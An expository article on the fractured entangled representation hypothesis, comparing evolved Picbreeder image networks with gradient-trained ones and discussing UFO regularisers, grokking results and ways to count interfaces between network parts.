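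To compare evolution with gradient descent, Kumar and colleagues first tried training the evolved skull network's graph from random weights, but all three attempts failed to reproduce the skull. They then converted the graph into ordinary layers in which any neuron can connect to any neuron in the next layer. If a connection in the evolved graph runs from layer 2 to layer 7, the layered version passes the value through four extra neurons that copy it. The conversion doesn't change what the network computes. Gradient descent, again starting from random weights, could train this layered version to draw nearly the same skull.

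### Fractured and entangled representations

To compare the networks, Kumar and colleagues call a representation fractured if separate mechanisms do a job that one mechanism could do, and entangled if functions that should be independent affect each other. They call the combination a fractured entangled representation. The opposite is a unified factored representation, in which the network performs each function once and keeps independent functions apart.

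Here are two ways to compute a value that is the same on the left and right of an image:

```
unified:      s = |x|                              y = w × s
fractured:    l = ReLU(-x)      r = ReLU(x)        y = w1 × l + w2 × r
```

With every weight set to 1, both versions give y = |x|. If we raise w to 1.5, the unified version's output rises equally on both sides, to 1.2 at x = 0.8 and x = −0.8. If we raise only w2 to 1.5, the fractured version's output rises to 1.2 at x = 0.8 but stays at 0.8 at x = −0.8.

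The copying network from the clustering section is an example of entanglement, at least when we look at its weights one by one. For the inputs (1, 0), raising the x1-to-h1 weight from 1 to 1.2 changes the outputs from (1, 0) to (1.1, 0.1), so it affects the copy of x2 as well as the copy of x1.

The hypothesis is that training a network directly towards a fixed objective tends to produce fractured and entangled representations. If this is true of large models, a researcher looking for the part that does addition may find many partial mechanisms, each of which also affects other things.

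### Two networks for the same skull

In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists through the later ones. Some neurons produce the overall shape, and others features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. The layered version contains only 24 distinct patterns because its other neurons mostly copy values forward.

The gradient-trained network has many more patterns, and they look like an irregular patchwork. Many contain fine ripples that don't look much like a skull. Kumar and colleagues found no clear representation of the symmetry in any of the 12 layers before the output.

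They next varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, one weight changes the height of the mouth and another makes the skull appear to wink. Most changes keep the picture recognisable as a skull. In the gradient-trained network, changing a weight usually breaks the symmetry and distorts the picture in ways that don't correspond to any feature.

The butterfly and the apple gave similar results. In the evolved apple network, a single weight swings the stem without changing the rest of the apple, while in the trained one, a weight that changes the apple's size also changes the stem. Kumar and colleagues also trained networks with only ReLU neurons and found the same kind of disorder, so the unusual activation functions don't explain it.

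Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained skull network was orderly along directions that don't line up with its neurons, like the networks that Saha and colleagues studied. They redrew each layer along its principal components, the directions in which its activity varies most, and the patterns looked only slightly more organised. When they varied the weights along random directions, the evolved skull still changed in meaningful ways, while the trained one still became distorted.

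These tests are better evidence against the objection for symmetry than for separate functions. Any mixture of symmetrical patterns is symmetrical, so if a layer contained only symmetrical patterns along some set of directions, its neurons would look symmetrical too. But a random direction will usually mix functions that are separate along other directions. In the copying network, the sum and difference of the hidden neurons separate the two functions perfectly, yet a change along a random direction would normally affect both outputs. A search for directions that control the eyes and mouth separately, like the one Saha and colleagues used, would be a stronger test of whether the skull network is entangled.

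### What else could explain the difference

The comparison shows that two networks with the same output can be organised very differently inside. It's less clear why the two skull networks differ, because their histories differed in several ways and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

Picbreeder's users chose the evolved images, and people tend to like symmetry. They also chose among mutated copies, so a line of images survived if some of its mutations produced pictures that users wanted to keep. This favours networks in which small random changes produce good-looking pictures. Varying a single weight tests almost exactly that, so the test is somewhat unfair to networks trained by gradient descent. Their training error depended only on how closely the finished picture matched the target.

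The evolved graph also has far fewer connections than the layered network that gradient descent started with. Removing connections can make circuits easier to read, as it did in the weight-sparse language models. Kumar and colleagues didn't train a sparse skull network for comparison, and they leave pruning and penalties on connections to future work.

The evidence is mainly visual and comes from tiny networks. Kumar and colleagues discuss three pictures in detail, though they cite a 2018 study by Huizinga and colleagues which found that separate control over meaningful features is common in Picbreeder networks. They say the weight changes they show are broadly representative, and they have published the full set for the three pictures. But they don't give a numerical score for how fractured or entangled a network is, so it's hard to say how large the difference is or whether it would hold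 for most images.

Evolution alone doesn't seem to be the explanation. In 2011, Woolley and Stanley used NEAT to evolve networks with existing Picbreeder images as fixed targets. The resulting networks had significantly more neurons and connections than the originals. Kumar and colleagues take this as a hint of the same disorder, which they expect whenever evolution has a single fixed objective.

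They think the order of discovery matters more. The skull's ancestors became symmetrical between the 20th and 36th iterations, long before they looked like a skull, so later mutations could add features to a picture that was already symmetrical. Gradient descent instead fitted a network to the finished skull from the start, and that network could learn the two sides separately. NEAT also starts with small networks, which may have helped because a small network has room for only a few basic patterns.

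### Reactions, and evidence from larger models

Published work seems to extend the hypothesis more than dispute it, and a dedicated critique is hard to find. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates it in terms of cause and effect: two representations can be equivalent on ordinary observations but lead to different predictions about what happens after an intervention. This helps describe the problem but adds no new evidence that large models have it.

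Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but each time gave ten instead of nine as the total for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. They conclude that it used different procedures for different objects. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. They argue that it may have learned one general procedure, or only enough separate ones to cover the gaps.

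This makes the hypothesis difficult to test by asking the network questions. Inconsistent answers are evidence of fracture, though they can have other causes, such as unfamiliar wording, and consistent answers aren't evidence against it. Studies of internal mechanisms are more informative. Kumar and colleagues cite research on a transformer trained on the board game Othello, which appeared to track the board using many local rules, each covering a particular arrangement of pieces.

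On the other side, researchers have found that language models represent counts, colours and days of the week along regular curves or surfaces in their activity. In *Are UFOs Real?*, which shares two authors with the original work, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) suggest that models may learn orderly representations of topics with plenty of training data and disorderly ones where data is scarce. They also warn that a representation people can't interpret isn't necessarily bad.

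### Seeking regularity with gradient descent

If the path matters more than evolution itself, it might be possible to steer gradient descent along a better one. Sheppard and colleagues introduced unified factored organizers, or UFOs, for this purpose. A UFO is a second network that learns to compress the main network's activity into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. The main network tries to do its task while keeping its activity easy to compress:

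```
total loss = task error + λ × (UFO's reconstruction error)
```

The constant λ sets how much regularity matters. Before compressing the activity, the method rescales it to a standard size, so the main network can't reduce the penalty by making all its values small. The UFO learns only from the activity that it already reconstructs best. Otherwise, it might learn to reproduce the irregular patterns too, and the main network would be under less pressure to change them.

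There are two versions. One compresses each neuron's activity over all inputs. For a 256 × 256 pixel picture of a butterfly, it compresses 65,536 values into two numbers, with some extra information about the neuron's layer and activation function. The other compresses a whole layer's activity at one pixel, which is more practical for large sets of inputs.

Both versions produced some butterfly networks with more regular and symmetrical neurons than ordinary training did. Sheppard and colleagues judged this by eye, and the results varied with the random starting weights. The networks they show drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately.

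The resulting networks aren't necessarily unified, with one mechanism per function. The version that compresses one neuron at a time produced many redundant neurons, and ten copies of the same symmetrical pattern are still easy to compress. The penalty also doesn't count connections or limit how many values pass between groups of neurons.

The numerical evidence comes from a small transformer that learned division modulo 97. In this task, a network often memorises its training examples long before it learns to solve new ones, a delay known as grokking. The table shows the median number of training steps before the model solved at least 99% of new problems. All runs used weight decay, which keeps the weights small, and the UFOs compressed the model's attention.

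| UFO | Compressing one attention connection over many problems | Compressing a layer's attention on one problem |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98,000 | 98,000 |
| Learns only from the activity it reconstructs best | 8,000 | 13,000 |
| Learns from all activity | 38,000 | 41,000 |
| Random, never trained | only 1 of 8 runs succeeded | 33,000 |

In the best case, the model needed about one-twelfth as many steps. Without weight decay, the median fell from 1,255,000 steps to 11,000, although two of the eight runs with the UFO never succeeded. The saving in computation is smaller than these figures suggest because running and training the UFO also takes computation.

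A random, untrained UFO also helped in the layer version, and did better than one that learned from all activity. So some of the benefit must come just from forcing the activity through a narrow bottleneck. Faster generalisation doesn't show that the model has distinct parts either. Liu and colleagues trained a modular addition network that was perfectly accurate, but three parallel modules contributed to every answer.

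UFOs still need testing on large models. The version for single neurons needs a fixed place for every possible input, which is impossible for ordinary text. Both versions currently assume that each position in a sequence always has the same role.

### Nobody has counted the interfaces

None of these studies reports how many values pass between the parts of an evolved network. Clune and colleagues come closest, since they found nodes that answer the left or right question perfectly. Munn and Gallagher measured only Q, which doesn't count values. Kumar's and Sheppard's groups looked at the patterns inside neurons and the effects of changing weights.

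Reusing a pattern could help keep an interface narrow. If the eyes, nose and mouth all use the same symmetrical pattern, the part that produces that pattern has to output only one value. However, each feature might also need several other patterns from elsewhere in the network, and pictures of the neurons don't show how many.

The evolved skull network is small enough for a computer to examine every possible part. If we treat its 24 distinct patterns as nodes, there are 2^24, or about 17 million, possible parts. For each one, the computer could count the values entering and leaving and check whether the part is convex. The count should use the original graph, because the layered version contains copies of the same values. Kumar and colleagues have published the data for the skull, butterfly and apple networks, so other researchers could do this without evolving new networks.
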